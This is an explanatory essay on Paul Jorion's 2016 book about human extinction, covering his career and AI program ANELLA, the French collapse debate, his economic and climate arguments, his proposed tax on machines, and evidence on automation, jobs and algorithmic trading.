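# Paul Jorion's essay on human extinction, "Le dernier qui s'en va éteint la lumière" (2016)

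## Who is Paul Jorion, and what kind of book did he write?

Paul Jorion's *Le dernier qui s'en va éteint la lumière* ("The last one to leave turns out the light", 2016) is a French essay on the extinction of humanity. Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist born in 1946, had by then also written artificial intelligence software, traded futures and priced loans, and he was known in France for having warned of the American subprime crisis. Jorion argues that humanity is on course to die out within two or three generations, because its economy drives it to exhaust the planet while automated systems slip out of its control. He thinks only a collective, worldwide response could change that course, and he doubts that people want one.

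This account of the book is based on three texts. The first is a 2016 summary for library catalogues from Electre, a French book-trade database. The second is an interview of 4 April 2016 by Pierre Belmont, *Nous avons lancé le processus de deuil de notre propre espèce* ("We have begun the process of mourning our own species"). The third is an abstract for Jorion's later book *Who were We?*, in which he looks back on the 2016 essay.

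### Career before 2016

Jorion trained as an anthropologist. *Who am I?*, the career page on his website, lists studies in Paris under Claude Lévi-Strauss and in Cambridge under Meyer Fortes and Edmund Leach. He wrote his doctoral thesis on his fieldwork as a sea fisherman. He also worked on the algebra of kinship, which describes a society's marriage rules mathematically, and trained as a psychoanalyst. After teaching anthropology in Brussels and Cambridge, he spent part of the 1980s working on United Nations development projects in Africa.

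Jorion held a post in social anthropology at Cambridge from 1979 to 1984, and he places his work on artificial intelligence at British Telecom, from 1987 to 1990. These dates do not support Belmont's claim that he taught artificial intelligence at Cambridge in the 1980s, before anyone called it that. Researchers had also been using the term since the 1950s. The two jobs are linked, though, because Jorion later applied mathematical tools from his kinship research to memory.

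Jorion described how he came to work in artificial intelligence in *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024), an interview with the Belgian business daily L'Écho. In 1987 he had just joined a computing laboratory for the human sciences in Paris. At a conference in Bordeaux, an Englishman approached him in the corridor and offered him a place in the artificial intelligence team that British Telecom was setting up. There he wrote a program called ANELLA (Associative Network with Emergent Logical and Learning Abilities).

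ANELLA implemented in software a theory of how people come to say what they say. One established way to represent knowledge in a computer was the "semantic network", which represents words as points and the relations between them as lines. Jorion (1989), in *An alternative neural network representation for conceptual knowledge*, swapped the two, putting words on the lines and relations at the points. His *Outline of Principes des systèmes intelligents*, a summary of his 1990 book on the subject, illustrates the reason with the word "apple", which carries one piece of information as a link between Adam and Eve and another as a link between pear and plum. A memory that stores "apple" once, as a single point, mixes the two. Jorion's network instead stores pairs of words, and "apple" appears in as many pairs as it has associations.

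Pairs join into chains. Jorion's *Thought as Word Dynamics*, a 2000 manuscript on the same model, pairs "cat" with "feline" and "feline" with "mammal". "Emergent logical abilities" means that such a chain provides the basis for inferring that a cat is a mammal, even though nobody wrote a rule of logic into the program.

Jorion drew on psychoanalysis to determine which chain the program utters. Each word pair carries an "affect value", a number for how much it matters to the speaker. A remark from outside upsets the balance of these values. The reply follows a path through the network that reduces the tension, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and the program then adds grammatical words such as "nonetheless" to hold the sentence together. Speaking changes the values along the path, and the network settles until the next disturbance. Word pairs grow stronger with use, so the system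 can learn from conversation.

It is hard to judge how well ANELLA talked, because the abstract of Jorion's 1989 paper points to examples of the program at work but gives no measure of performance. The project stopped in 1990 because, as he told L'Écho, the army had funded it and the Cold War was over. It would be generous to count this work as expertise in the machine learning of 2016, which worked on different principles. But the project does show how Jorion thought about people. In the manuscript, he describes human speech as automatic and deterministic, with intention playing no part in producing it, a view that gives little reason to think only humans can talk.

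Jorion then moved into finance. He traded futures at a French bank in 1990 and 1991, and from 1998 to 2007 he worked for lenders and consultancies in London and California, ending as a risk manager at the mortgage company Countrywide. His 2016 book complains that automated systems have escaped human control, and he had helped build some of them while working in finance. He took part in the early development of high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders faster than a person can follow, and he worked on e-MITS, a fully automated system for allocating home loans at the lender IndyMac.

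Jorion's reputation rests on the subprime crisis, the wave of defaults on mortgages to Americans with weak credit that led to the crash of 2008. He says that he saw it coming in 2005, while at Countrywide, but the public evidence is a book from 2007, *Vers la crise du capitalisme américain?* ("Towards a crisis of American capitalism?"). The profile *Paul Jorion* by Éditions Textuel, one of his publishers, credits that book with predicting the crisis, but omits "Vers" ("towards") and the question mark from its title. Adrien de Tricornot reviewed Jorion's next book, *L'implosion*, in *Le Monde* in June 2008, three months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed, under a punning headline that Jorion posted in English as "Foresight and Despair".

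According to Belmont, by 2016 people described Jorion either as a prophet of doom or as the man who had predicted the crisis and been ignored. That forecast is a reason to take him seriously, but it concerned a market he worked in and looked only a few years ahead. It is weak evidence of how well he can predict humanity's fate over most of a century.

### The book

Fayard, a large Paris publisher, released the essay by the start of April 2016 in a series called "Documents". It is subtitled *Essai sur l'extinction de l'humanité* and runs to 281 pages with a bibliography. Zweitausendeins in Leipzig published a German edition in 2018 as *Der Letzte macht das Licht aus. Ein Essay über die Auslöschung der menschlichen Spezies*. The German subtitle continues the title's joke, since *Auslöschung* can mean both putting out a light and wiping out a people.

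Electre's summary presents the book as a metaphysical and anthropological description of the human species, with its strengths and weaknesses. In this account, resources run out, the race for profit drives the process, and humanity gradually dies out unless it finds collective solutions. The summary doesn't mention machines, but Belmont reports that Jorion writes at length about robots and their effect on work, and he arranges the argument under three losses of control, over the environment, finance and automated systems. Looking back, Jorion himself recalled the book as a description of how people respond to the threat, a response he thought soft to the point of denial. He added that people childishly demand that any remedy first be shown to turn a profit.

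Jorion was writing for the general public. In the interview he says that the first task is to create a critical mass of aware people, and that he tries to do this through his books. He also told Belmont that, paradoxically, the richest one per cent listened to him most attentively, and that any change would have to involve them.

The book is an essay, as both subtitles indicate, not a quantified risk assessment. Such an assessment would define an event, fix a period, estimate the probability (say, 5 per cent before 2100) and show how the figure was calculated, so that critics could dispute the inputs. Jorion gives a period of two or three generations from 2016, which would end between 2066 and 2106 if a generation is 25 to 30 years, but he gives no probability. With no calculation to check, readers have to judge whether his reasons lead to his conclusion.

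### Extinction, collapse and two words about technology

Extinction means the death of every human being. Societal collapse means the breakdown of the institutions and supplies that a large population depends on, and people may survive it. Suppose ten thousand people on an island depend on a weekly supply ship, and it stops coming. The power station runs out of fuel, the hospital closes, and hunger and disease kill all but five hundred islanders, who fish, grow potatoes and raise children. Their society has collapsed, but the islanders are extinct only if the survivors die out too.

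The gap between the two is very large. In a population of eight billion, a catastrophe that killed 99.9 per cent of people would leave eight million alive. An argument that supplies and governments will fail therefore needs a further step to explain why no group anywhere survives.

Jorion did not always hold to the stronger claim. When Belmont asked him to picture the world in 2100, he predicted a massive reduction in the population, which implies some survivors, and he feared a world war in which somebody would almost certainly use nuclear weapons. Yet 2100 is 84 years after the book, close to the end of the period in which he expected the species to disappear.

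The terms transhumanism and posthumanism also come up whenever Jorion discusses machines. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Herbrechter (2025), in *Qui était l'humain?*, calls it a "philosophy" (his inverted commas) that aims to enhance humans until they are immortal or nearly so. He distinguishes it from posthumanism, an intellectual movement that questions the idea of "man" inherited from humanism. Jorion rejects transhumanism as messianic, and told Belmont that he believed in robots, not in cyborgs (people with machine parts).

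The technological singularity is an event, not a programme. In 2024, eight years after the book came out, Jorion defined it to L'Écho as the moment when artificial intelligence makes exponential progress and rapidly surpasses human intelligence because it can program itself. The two ideas often appear together, notably in the work of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, but neither requires the other. A person can expect machines to overtake us and still think, as Jorion did in 2016, that no human being will live on inside them.

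### The French debate

Other writers have also addressed human extinction. About ten years before Jorion's essay, Yves Paccalet published a darkly humorous pamphlet, reissued as *L'humanité disparaîtra, bon débarras* (2021) ("Humanity will disappear, good riddance"), with thirteen disaster scenarios that include new viruses and nuclear war. Another essay, *La fin de l'humanité*, approaches the subject through demography. Its table of contents, published by Champ Vallon (2016), describes a tendency for population to shrink and then vanish, while acknowledging that present appearances suggest the opposite. Charles Frankel's *Extinctions*, also from 2016, compares the human case with that of the dinosaurs. In a review titled *Will We Soon Be Extinct*, Calame (2017) described it as a reminder of how fragile the conditions of our life are.

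Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens gave the French discussion its vocabulary with *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"), published by Seuil in 2015. In it they coined the word *collapsologie* for the study of the expected collapse of industrial civilisation. François Bonnet's November 2015 review, *Introduction à la collapsologie*, sets out their reasoning. Economy and population grow exponentially while most resources are finite. Oil matters most, because cheap energy underlies food production, the stocking of supermarkets and heating, and extracting fuel takes ever more energy. Oil extraction also depends on enormous investments, so an oil crisis would probably bring a financial one. Warming, dying species and emptying oceans add to these problems, and Servigne and Stevens think too many crises are under way at once for an orderly transition.

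Bonnet finds the synthesis of climate and energy research good and the rest uneven. He thinks collapse is possible and even probable, but not certain, and he reads the authors as treating it as inevitable. His main complaint is that they say so little about the forms a collapse would take, although there are many fallen civilisations to study. They prefer to work out how to live wisely before the collapse, and they present it as an opportunity for rebirth, which Bonnet expects many readers to find a little mystical.

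Jorion shares much of Servigne and Stevens's diagnosis, including finite resources and a financial system that makes matters worse. But they foresee the end of a civilisation, with people left to build something after it, while he foresees the end of the species. Jorion is nevertheless less resigned. Servigne and Stevens hold that it is too late to change course and that people should start thinking about how to live through the collapse. Jorion wants massive investment and everyone working towards a common world objective, and he told Belmont that people who trust in their bicycles and vegetable gardens are in denial.

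They also disagree about technology. Servigne and Stevens doubt that nuclear or renewable energy can replace oil, because both rely on complex equipment that needs oil and scarce materials. Jorion expects machines to outlast us, which assumes that something will keep them supplied.

In 2016 only a minority took part in this debate. According to an essay finished in 2019 and excerpted on the French literary site Fabula, people who described collapse had for decades met with refutation at best and sarcasm at worst. The mood changed, by its account, around the time schoolchildren began to strike on Fridays. Some of the earlier resistance was justified. The Canadian writer Naomi Klein had argued in a book on climate change that it would be too late to act in ten or fifteen years, and Bonnet answers that nobody knows how much time remains before dramatic crises arrive. The same doubt applies to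 Jorion's count of the generations humanity has left.

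## Why did he think humanity might die out within two or three generations?

Jorion based his argument on three losses of control, over the environment, finance and automated systems, and held that trouble in one worsens the others. The economy has to grow, growth wrecks the environment, and nobody counts the damage as a cost. Governments sign treaties to limit the damage and then fail to carry them out. People use machines to deal with problems of their own making, and lose control of the machines too. Jorion also told Belmont that the world of 2016 was in a crisis similar to that of 1914, and he feared it would end the same way.

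None of this fixes a date, and falling birth rates could not make a species of billions disappear in two or three generations. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, so eight billion people would still have roughly a billion great-grandchildren. Jorion's time scale therefore requires something that kills enormous numbers of people.

### Why growth continues

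Jorion gave two different reasons why the economy has to grow. In the interview, he said that Europeans want to keep their welfare state but have made it depend entirely on growth. A year later, in *Vers un nouveau monde* ("Towards a new world", 2017), a short programme of reforms, he wrote that the only purpose of growth was to pay interest and dividends to the owners of capital. If that were its only purpose, ending growth would deprive only investors of income, but if the welfare state depends on growth, ending it would also threaten pensions and hospitals.

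Neither reason quite shows that growth is compulsory. Suppose a farmer borrows 100 sacks of grain and owes 105 after the harvest. If the harvest never gets bigger, the extra five sacks come out of what the farmer's family would have eaten. The village can go on this way as long as the lender eats the five sacks or spends them locally. If the lender keeps lending them out again, the village gets into trouble because its debts grow while its harvest doesn't. Interest therefore makes a stagnant economy harsher for debtors, which is a weaker claim than Jorion's.

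Jorion's argument about environmental damage is stronger. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. For example, a factory that poisons a river doesn't pay for the lost fish, so its goods sell too cheaply and people buy too many of them. *Vers un nouveau monde* traces part of the problem to property law. Ownership in the Roman tradition combines the rights to use a thing, enjoy its fruits, and dispose of it as one likes (*abusus*). Jorion argues that legislators have restricted *abusus* for private individuals but left companies largely free to use up what nature cannot replace.

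A few months after COP21, the Paris climate conference of December 2015, Jorion said that people are very good at making treaties but never put them into practice. He was wrong to say "never", because governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and they had substitutes to sell, whereas the whole economy depends on fossil fuels.

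The complaint that people consider a remedy only if it makes a profit fits climate policy better. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, including those who did nothing. An investor can't charge the whole world for a cooler climate, so measures that are well worth their price will fail a test of profit. Jorion makes a similar point in 2017, writing that no employer could pay what the collective effort is worth. Solar panels are a partial exception, since public subsidies helped make them cheap enough to sell on their own merits.

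*Vers un nouveau monde* adds two obstacles. Companies that sell harmful products have misled the public about the dangers, a charge Jorion takes from the American historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. And people resist giving up capitalism, though it no longer meets their needs.

### The environmental figures

Jorion likes to say that humanity uses 1.6 planets a year. The number comes from the ecological footprint, an estimate of the productive land and sea needed to supply what people consume and to absorb some of their waste. People can use more than one planet by drawing down stocks. If a forest grows by 10 cubic metres of wood a year and its owner cuts 16, the owner is using 1.6 forests, and the extra 6 cubic metres reduce the stock of standing trees.

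How long that can last depends on the size of the stock. If growth is unchanged, 60 cubic metres of standing wood runs out in ten years and 6,000 lasts a thousand, though the ratio is 1.6 in both cases. Jorion said one need not be gifted at mathematics to see that a limit is coming soon, but the ratio doesn't show that it is soon. Belmont adds a Global Footprint Network estimate that consumption at the current pace would require two planets by 2030, which doesn't show it either.

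Linus Blomqvist and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *PLoS Biology* in 2013. More than half of the footprint is carbon dioxide, counted as the area of forest needed to absorb the emissions. Without carbon, humanity's footprint fits on one planet. The overshoot is therefore mostly the climate problem expressed in hectares, and listing 1.6 planets and global warming as separate threats largely counts the same thing twice. The footprint can also understate damage, because it barely reflects soil loss on farmland.

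Jorion told Belmont that even 2°C of warming by the end of the century would be a catastrophe and that the world was heading for 3 or 4°C. The lower end of that range was a fair reading of the evidence in 2016, but the outlook has improved since. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that policies in place by the end of 2020 would lead to about 3.2°C, with a range from 2.2 to 3.5°C. In its 2025 emissions gap report, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expected about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges. Jorion's 3°C is still possible and his 4°C now looks unlikely, but all these outcomes are catastrophic by his own standard.

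His list of consequences is loose. It includes Atlantic hurricanes, which happen every year, and the possibility that El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, might stop, although the more common worry is that its effects will get stronger. The wildlife figures in the 2017 book are also loose. According to one chapter, nearly half of vertebrates disappeared in thirty years, and according to another, 40 per cent of vertebrate populations did.

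Jorion also expected world population to fall massively by 2100. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and would still be about 10.2 billion in 2100. The projection extends trends in births, deaths and migration without accounting for a world war or a failure of the food supply, so it doesn't refute him, but it does mean that the fall he predicts depends entirely on such catastrophes.

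### The 120 per cent

The economic figure Jorion most liked to repeat was that the richest one per cent of Americans took 120 per cent of the wealth in 2012. Belmont took this to mean that the greediest were now taking next year's money as well, but there is a simpler explanation.

In January 2013 the Berkeley economist Emmanuel Saez updated his estimates of top American incomes. The Economic Populist's *The Only Ones Who Recovered from the Recession are the Top 1%* quotes his finding that the top one per cent had captured 121 per cent of income gains from 2009 to 2011. Naked Capitalism's *Yes, Virginia, the Rich Continue to Get Richer* (2013) carried the same number in its headline. Jorion's figure very probably comes from this estimate.

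One group's share of income growth can exceed 100 per cent when other people's incomes fall. In Saez's figures, the top one per cent received about 18 of every 100 dollars of income in 2009. Their incomes then grew by 11.2 per cent, adding 2 dollars, while everyone else's shrank by 0.4 per cent, removing about 30 cents. Total income rose by 1.70 dollars, so the top one per cent's 2 dollars was roughly 120 per cent of the increase. The extra money came from other people's falling incomes, not from the following year.

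So the figure describes income growth over two years of recovery, and Jorion turned it into a share of wealth in a different year. The figure was also out of date. In September 2013, *Striking it Richer* (Saez, 2013) added preliminary figures for 2012, when incomes rose by 19.6 per cent for the top 1 per cent and by 1.0 per cent for everyone else. The top 1 per cent's share of growth since 2009 fell to 95 per cent, and the growth rates imply that they took roughly four-fifths of the gains in 2012. Saez warned that some of the 2012 surge may have come from rich people taking income early to avoid a tax rise. His measure also leaves out taxes and government benefits, and it starts just after a crash that had cut top incomes by 36 per cent.

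The complaint behind the figure still holds after these corrections, since Saez found that the top one per cent captured just over two-thirds of income growth between 1993 and 2012. But Saez's data fit badly with Jorion's claim that growth exists to pay the owners of capital. Saez described the top earners of the time as the "working rich", mostly highly paid employees and new entrepreneurs rather than people living off old fortunes.

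Inequality does not by itself make a species extinct, so the argument has to connect the 120 per cent to the environment. The preface to *Vers un nouveau monde* does this by quoting the French economist Éloi Laurent, who says that the more of the new wealth a few people capture, the more growth everyone else needs to make up for it. If most people receive a fifth of any increase, the economy has to grow by 10 to make them better off by 2, whereas growth of 4 would be enough if they received half. This is a good argument for sharing income more equally, and it implies that inequality aggravates the environmental crisis.

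Jorion also thought another crash was close. In February 2016 he told Goffin (2016), in *Je crois que nous sommes au bord d'une récession mondiale* ("I believe we are on the brink of a world recession"), that money created by the American central bank had inflated a bubble instead of reaching the real economy. He said the system had been robust with one large flaw in 2008, but by 2016 everything was fragile. The next world recession came in 2020, with the pandemic.

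### The law of 1885

Jorion called speculation the one lethal function of finance, and told Belmont that the original sin was letting it into the economy in 1885. He meant the French law of 28 March 1885 on forward markets. Pluchet (1987) examined that law for the Senate in *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 28 mars 1885*, when the government wanted to amend it.

In a forward contract, two parties agree today on the price of something to be delivered later. Suppose a buyer promises to pay 100 francs for a bond at the end of the month, and by then it is worth 110. The seller can hand over the bond or pay the difference of 10 francs. If neither party intended to deliver anything, they have made a bet on the price.

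Article 1965 of the Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), barred anyone from suing over a gambling debt or a bet. Belgium inherited the same code, and a Belgian parliamentary bill, La Chambre's *Force obligatoire des marchés à terme*, describes how courts applied the article to forward deals that were not meant to end in delivery, which the Penal Code of 1810 made an offence. But judges struggled to tell which deals those were, and losers acting in bad faith could avoid paying by claiming they had only been gambling. The French law of 1885 ended that defence by recognising forward contracts as legal even when the parties settled by paying the difference in price.

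Jorion is right, then, that France once prohibited such bets and stopped in 1885. But speculation was already part of the economy before that year, since the losers who refused to pay had been speculating. The law changed whether the winners could collect.

Jorion wants to restore the old ban on speculation, which he defines as betting on a rise or fall in the price of financial securities. This definition is hard to apply because savers who buy shares don't expect them to fall, as a French Assemblée nationale text on financial regulation points out, so nearly everyone is a speculator to some degree. Narrower bans are workable; according to the same text, thirty countries, including France, banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in late 2008.

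### From catastrophe to extinction

Even if all this is true, some people could survive. Warming would cause mass death most directly through heat. According to Rue de l'échiquier's *Déclarer l'état d'urgence climatique* ("Declaring a climate emergency"), if the world warmed by more than 4°C, about three billion people would face average annual temperatures above 29°C, like those in the most arid parts of the Sahara. In tropical areas where several hundred million people live, the "wet-bulb" temperature, which combines heat and humidity, would regularly pass about 35°C. Above that level, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will eventually die. But this is more warming than UNEP now expects, and most people live outside these areas.

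Jorion's own account in 2017 puts more emphasis on human conflict. He expected drought and flooding to set off migrations on an unheard-of scale, and the resulting struggles to devastate previously peaceful regions. He feared this could lead to nuclear war, telling Belmont that humanity might resort to its "classic solutions", as in 1914.

He offered no evidence for the comparison with 1914, but later research supports his view of what such a war could do. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people within about two years. The survivors would still outnumber the people alive during the First World War.

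Jorion doesn't explain why people on remote islands, or in places where crops still grow, would die out as well. Calame calls a species causing its own extinction an unusual scenario in evolutionary biology. Even Do the Math's *Metastatic Modernity Launch*, which compares modern society to a terminal cancer, rejects the conclusion that everyone would die out, on the grounds that modernity is only one of many ways for people to live.

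The much smaller population that Jorion forecast for 2100 might still count as an existential catastrophe. In *Risque existentiel*, Vanderlinden also applies that term to a humanity that survives but never fulfils its potential.

### What he wanted people to do

Jorion thought a collective response could still prevent catastrophe. It would begin with degrowth, a deliberate reduction in production and consumption, which he considered the only way to avoid environmental disaster. But he also called for massive investment and work for everyone, and paying millions of people to insulate houses and build sea walls would add to measured economic output. These proposals conflict unless degrowth means using fewer materials and less energy.

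The 2017 programme is more specific. It would end companies' right to use up or dispose of anything non-renewable (*abusus*), on the principle that such things belong to humanity as a whole. It would add the cost of environmental damage to the price of frivolous goods, and people would have to give up those that do irreparable harm. Food, housing, clothing, health care, education, transport and internet access would be free. Jorion prefers this to a universal basic income, partly because people who didn't need the cash would spend it on things that harm the environment. He also fears that employers would cut wages in response, and cites French fishermen who won a guaranteed minimum price for their catch, after which buyers seldom offered more.

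Jorion wanted a ban on speculation and a tax on the work of machines. He expected the ban to send money back to the real economy and to remove the danger of one bankruptcy setting off another. Even if it did both, it might not help the climate, because the real economy includes coal mining. France or Belgium could adopt the ban on its own and press for it through European institutions, and he was confident that other countries would follow once they saw the benefits. Cutting the world's consumption is harder, because it requires governments to keep their promises to one another for decades, and Jorion says they never do.

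## How would machines come to replace humans?

Jorion's idea of replacement covers three changes: machines take over paid work, they run systems that people no longer control, and they still exist after the last human dies. None of these has to lead to another. A country could hand all its factories to robots and keep its people alive and comfortable, and humans could die out without leaving any machines running.

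### Work and the Sismondi tax

Jorion's main concern about work was income. He told Belmont that if nobody works any more, the wealth will go to lenders and managers. He did not object to the machines themselves. In *Vers un nouveau monde*, he asks who could regret that automata have replaced assembly-line workers, or that software reduces errors in medical diagnosis. He proposes taxing the machines, and named the tax after the Swiss economist Sismondi, whom he credits with the idea.

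In the 2016 version, anyone whom a robot replaces receives an income for life from a tax on the wealth the robot creates. Suppose a warehouse packer earns €30,000 a year, and her employer replaces her with a machine that costs €10,000 a year, including purchase, power and repairs. The company saves €20,000 a year. If the tax takes half of that, the packer receives €10,000 a year for life.

Taxing companies when machines replace their workers, and using the money to support those workers, runs into problems when a machine is scrapped after ten years but the warehouse packer it replaced lives for another forty. Her younger neighbour, whom the warehouse would otherwise have hired, gets nothing because no machine took a job from him. A rival company that uses machines from its first day has displaced nobody, so it pays no tax and can undercut the warehouse.

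Jorion's 2017 book allows for a common fund as well as payments from each machine to each worker, and proposes using the money to make his list of essentials free for everyone. He repeated this proposal to L'Écho in 2024. If 1,000 machines like the packer's each pay €10,000, they raise €10 million, which in a town of 20,000 people buys €500 of free meals and bus rides per person. The neighbour now benefits and the rival company has to pay, but the packer is far worse off than under the 2016 version.

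Somebody has to measure what a machine contributes. Jorion concedes that the gain is visible only while the machine works beside a person, and disappears into general statistics once the machine replaces that person. He would therefore tax the machine on the same scale as the human it replaced. That works for a machine that replaces a packer, who had a wage, but not for a search engine answering billions of questions that no clerk ever handled.

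Jorion also told L'Écho that, according to a British study, free essentials would cost a third as much as a universal income. He didn't name the study, but it was probably *Social prosperity for the future* (2017), a University College London report by Portes, Reed and Percy. They estimated that a package of free services would cost £42 billion a year. A modest basic income, including £60 a week for each adult over 25, would have cost about £140 billion, which gives Jorion's ratio. But the ratio depends on the basic income scheme used. Paying every citizen £73.10 a week, the jobseeker's rate at the time, would have cost nearly £250 billion. According to Human Wrongs Watch's *Universal Services More Effective Than a Universal Basic Income, Argues New Report* (2019), a later paper put the same £42 billion at less than a tenth of the cost of typical basic income schemes.

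The £42 billion pays only for 1.5 million new rent-free homes for people in need and a third of the meals of the 2.2 million households that struggle to afford food. Those meals cost about £2.20 each. Feeding all 66 million people in Britain three times a day at that price would cost roughly £160 billion, more than the modest basic income. The services are cheap largely because most people don't receive the expensive ones. This is also the best argument for them, because the same money shared out as cash would give each person about £12 a week, while somebody who uses every service gains £126.

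Portes and colleagues would pay for the package by lowering the income at which people start paying income tax. If machines took most of the jobs, income tax would raise less, and a government would need something like the Sismondi tax to replace the lost revenue.

### AlphaGo and the last human preserve

Jorion expected machines to master nearly every kind of task. His example was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game go in March 2016, a few weeks before the interview. Whenever people declare that only a human can do something, he told Belmont, a machine ends up doing it. Go was a good case, because it has far more possible positions than any computer can search. AlphaGo got round this by learning from human games which moves deserved attention. In 2024 Jorion added that a successor, which had learned from the rules alone, beat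 AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. (He called it AlphaZero, but the program with that score was AlphaGo Zero.)

Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. A family's quarrel over an inheritance can't be practised this way. AlphaGo was therefore good evidence of what machines can do in the many tasks that resemble Go in this respect, but weaker evidence of what they can do in others.

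Jorion wrote in 1989 that an emotional grasp of things would be the last ability left to humans, and he still thought so in 2016. He can hardly have meant that machines would never acquire it, because when he first wrote this he was working on ANELLA, a program that used numbers representing feeling to choose its words.

Jorion may have been wrong about the order. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, John Ayers and colleagues compared answers from doctors and from ChatGPT to 195 medical questions on a public forum. Health professionals, who didn't know which was which, judged 45 per cent of the chatbot's answers empathetic, against 5 per cent of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers and wrote much shorter replies. A kind tone doesn't prove that the writer feels anything, but an employer deciding whether to replace a helpline worker may care only about the tone.

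### The jobs evidence in late 2026

In 2017 Jorion wrote that robots and software would replace us before long. Nearly ten years later, American unemployment is 4.0 per cent, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count depends on what companies announce, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may not disclose AI's role.

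Machines may also replace people without layoffs, if companies hire fewer of them. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). The gap comes from people whom companies never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI as a possible cause, though companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. If AI is the cause, these people are in the position of the packer's neighbour, and they would receive nothing under the 2016 version of the Sismondi tax.

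The claim about who gets the money has more support. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). The year is on course to be the first below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. These figures fit Jorion's prediction only loosely, since pay includes managers' salaries and the rest includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed.

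Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason to expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations adapt. For instance, a hospital whose software reads scans better than its radiologists still has to settle who is liable for a mistake and reorganise work around the software. Such a delay is compatible with Jorion's time scale of two or three generations.

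### Control and the stock market

Jorion gave the stock exchange as an example of lost control. A trader, he told Belmont, can practically switch the robot on, let it run all day and close up in the evening without having done anything. The market used to stay stable partly because human errors cancelled each other out. Robots make fewer errors, so the market can race ahead with no human to slow it down. According to the French business magazine Enjeux Les Echos (2012), high-frequency trading rose from 15 to 54 per cent of transactions in American shares in the four years to late 2010.

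The argument about errors resembles a result from a stock market simulation that Jorion presented in Kyoto in 2006, in the paper *Adam Smith's "Invisible Hand" Revisited*. He summarised it in *Stock prices and the shape of randomness* (2007). When the simulated traders bought or sold as if by tossing a coin, the market was fairly steady. When they developed strategies, crashes became more likely. Some strategies follow the trend and others bet against it, and the two rarely balance each other as well as random trades do.

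If 10,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, about 5,000 buy and 5,000 sell, and the number of buyers typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50. Suppose 2,000 of them instead sell whenever the price has just dropped. After a dip, all 2,000 sell while the other 8,000 split roughly evenly, which makes about 6,000 sellers and 4,000 buyers. The price drops again, so the same 2,000 keep selling.

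So errors steady the market only when they are independent, and in 1929 crowds of human sellers all made the same error without any computers. In a letter to Jorion, the physicist Didier Sornette noted that populations swing widely where one predator hunts one prey, but much less where there are many species. He wondered whether financial cycles come from a similar lack of diversity. This suggests worrying about programs that all behave alike, even if they make few errors. The simulation compared following a strategy with tossing a coin, and a human can follow a strategy as well as a computer can.

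A real example occurred on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

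Jorion was right that events can move too fast for a person to step in. But the program sold without regard to price, a mistake a human seller would probably have avoided, so the episode is weak evidence that machines cause trouble by making too few errors. The same investor had earlier sold a similar quantity partly by hand, which took more than five hours. The safeguard that worked in May 2010 was also automatic, but people could still overrule the machines, and they later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

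The British government's Foresight project examined the broader fear that computer trading makes markets unstable. Its final report in 2012 found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility, but warned that programs reacting to one another could cause severe instability in particular circumstances. Such instability would be a serious problem for a stock exchange, but it would fall far short of people losing control of their society.

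### Mourning our own species

Jorion used astronomy to support the idea that machines would succeed humans. He told Belmont that scientists now search space for lost civilisations rather than for life, looking for beings who mastered the atom and then died out, leaving "intelligent" machines behind. He took this as an admission that we have begun to mourn our own species.

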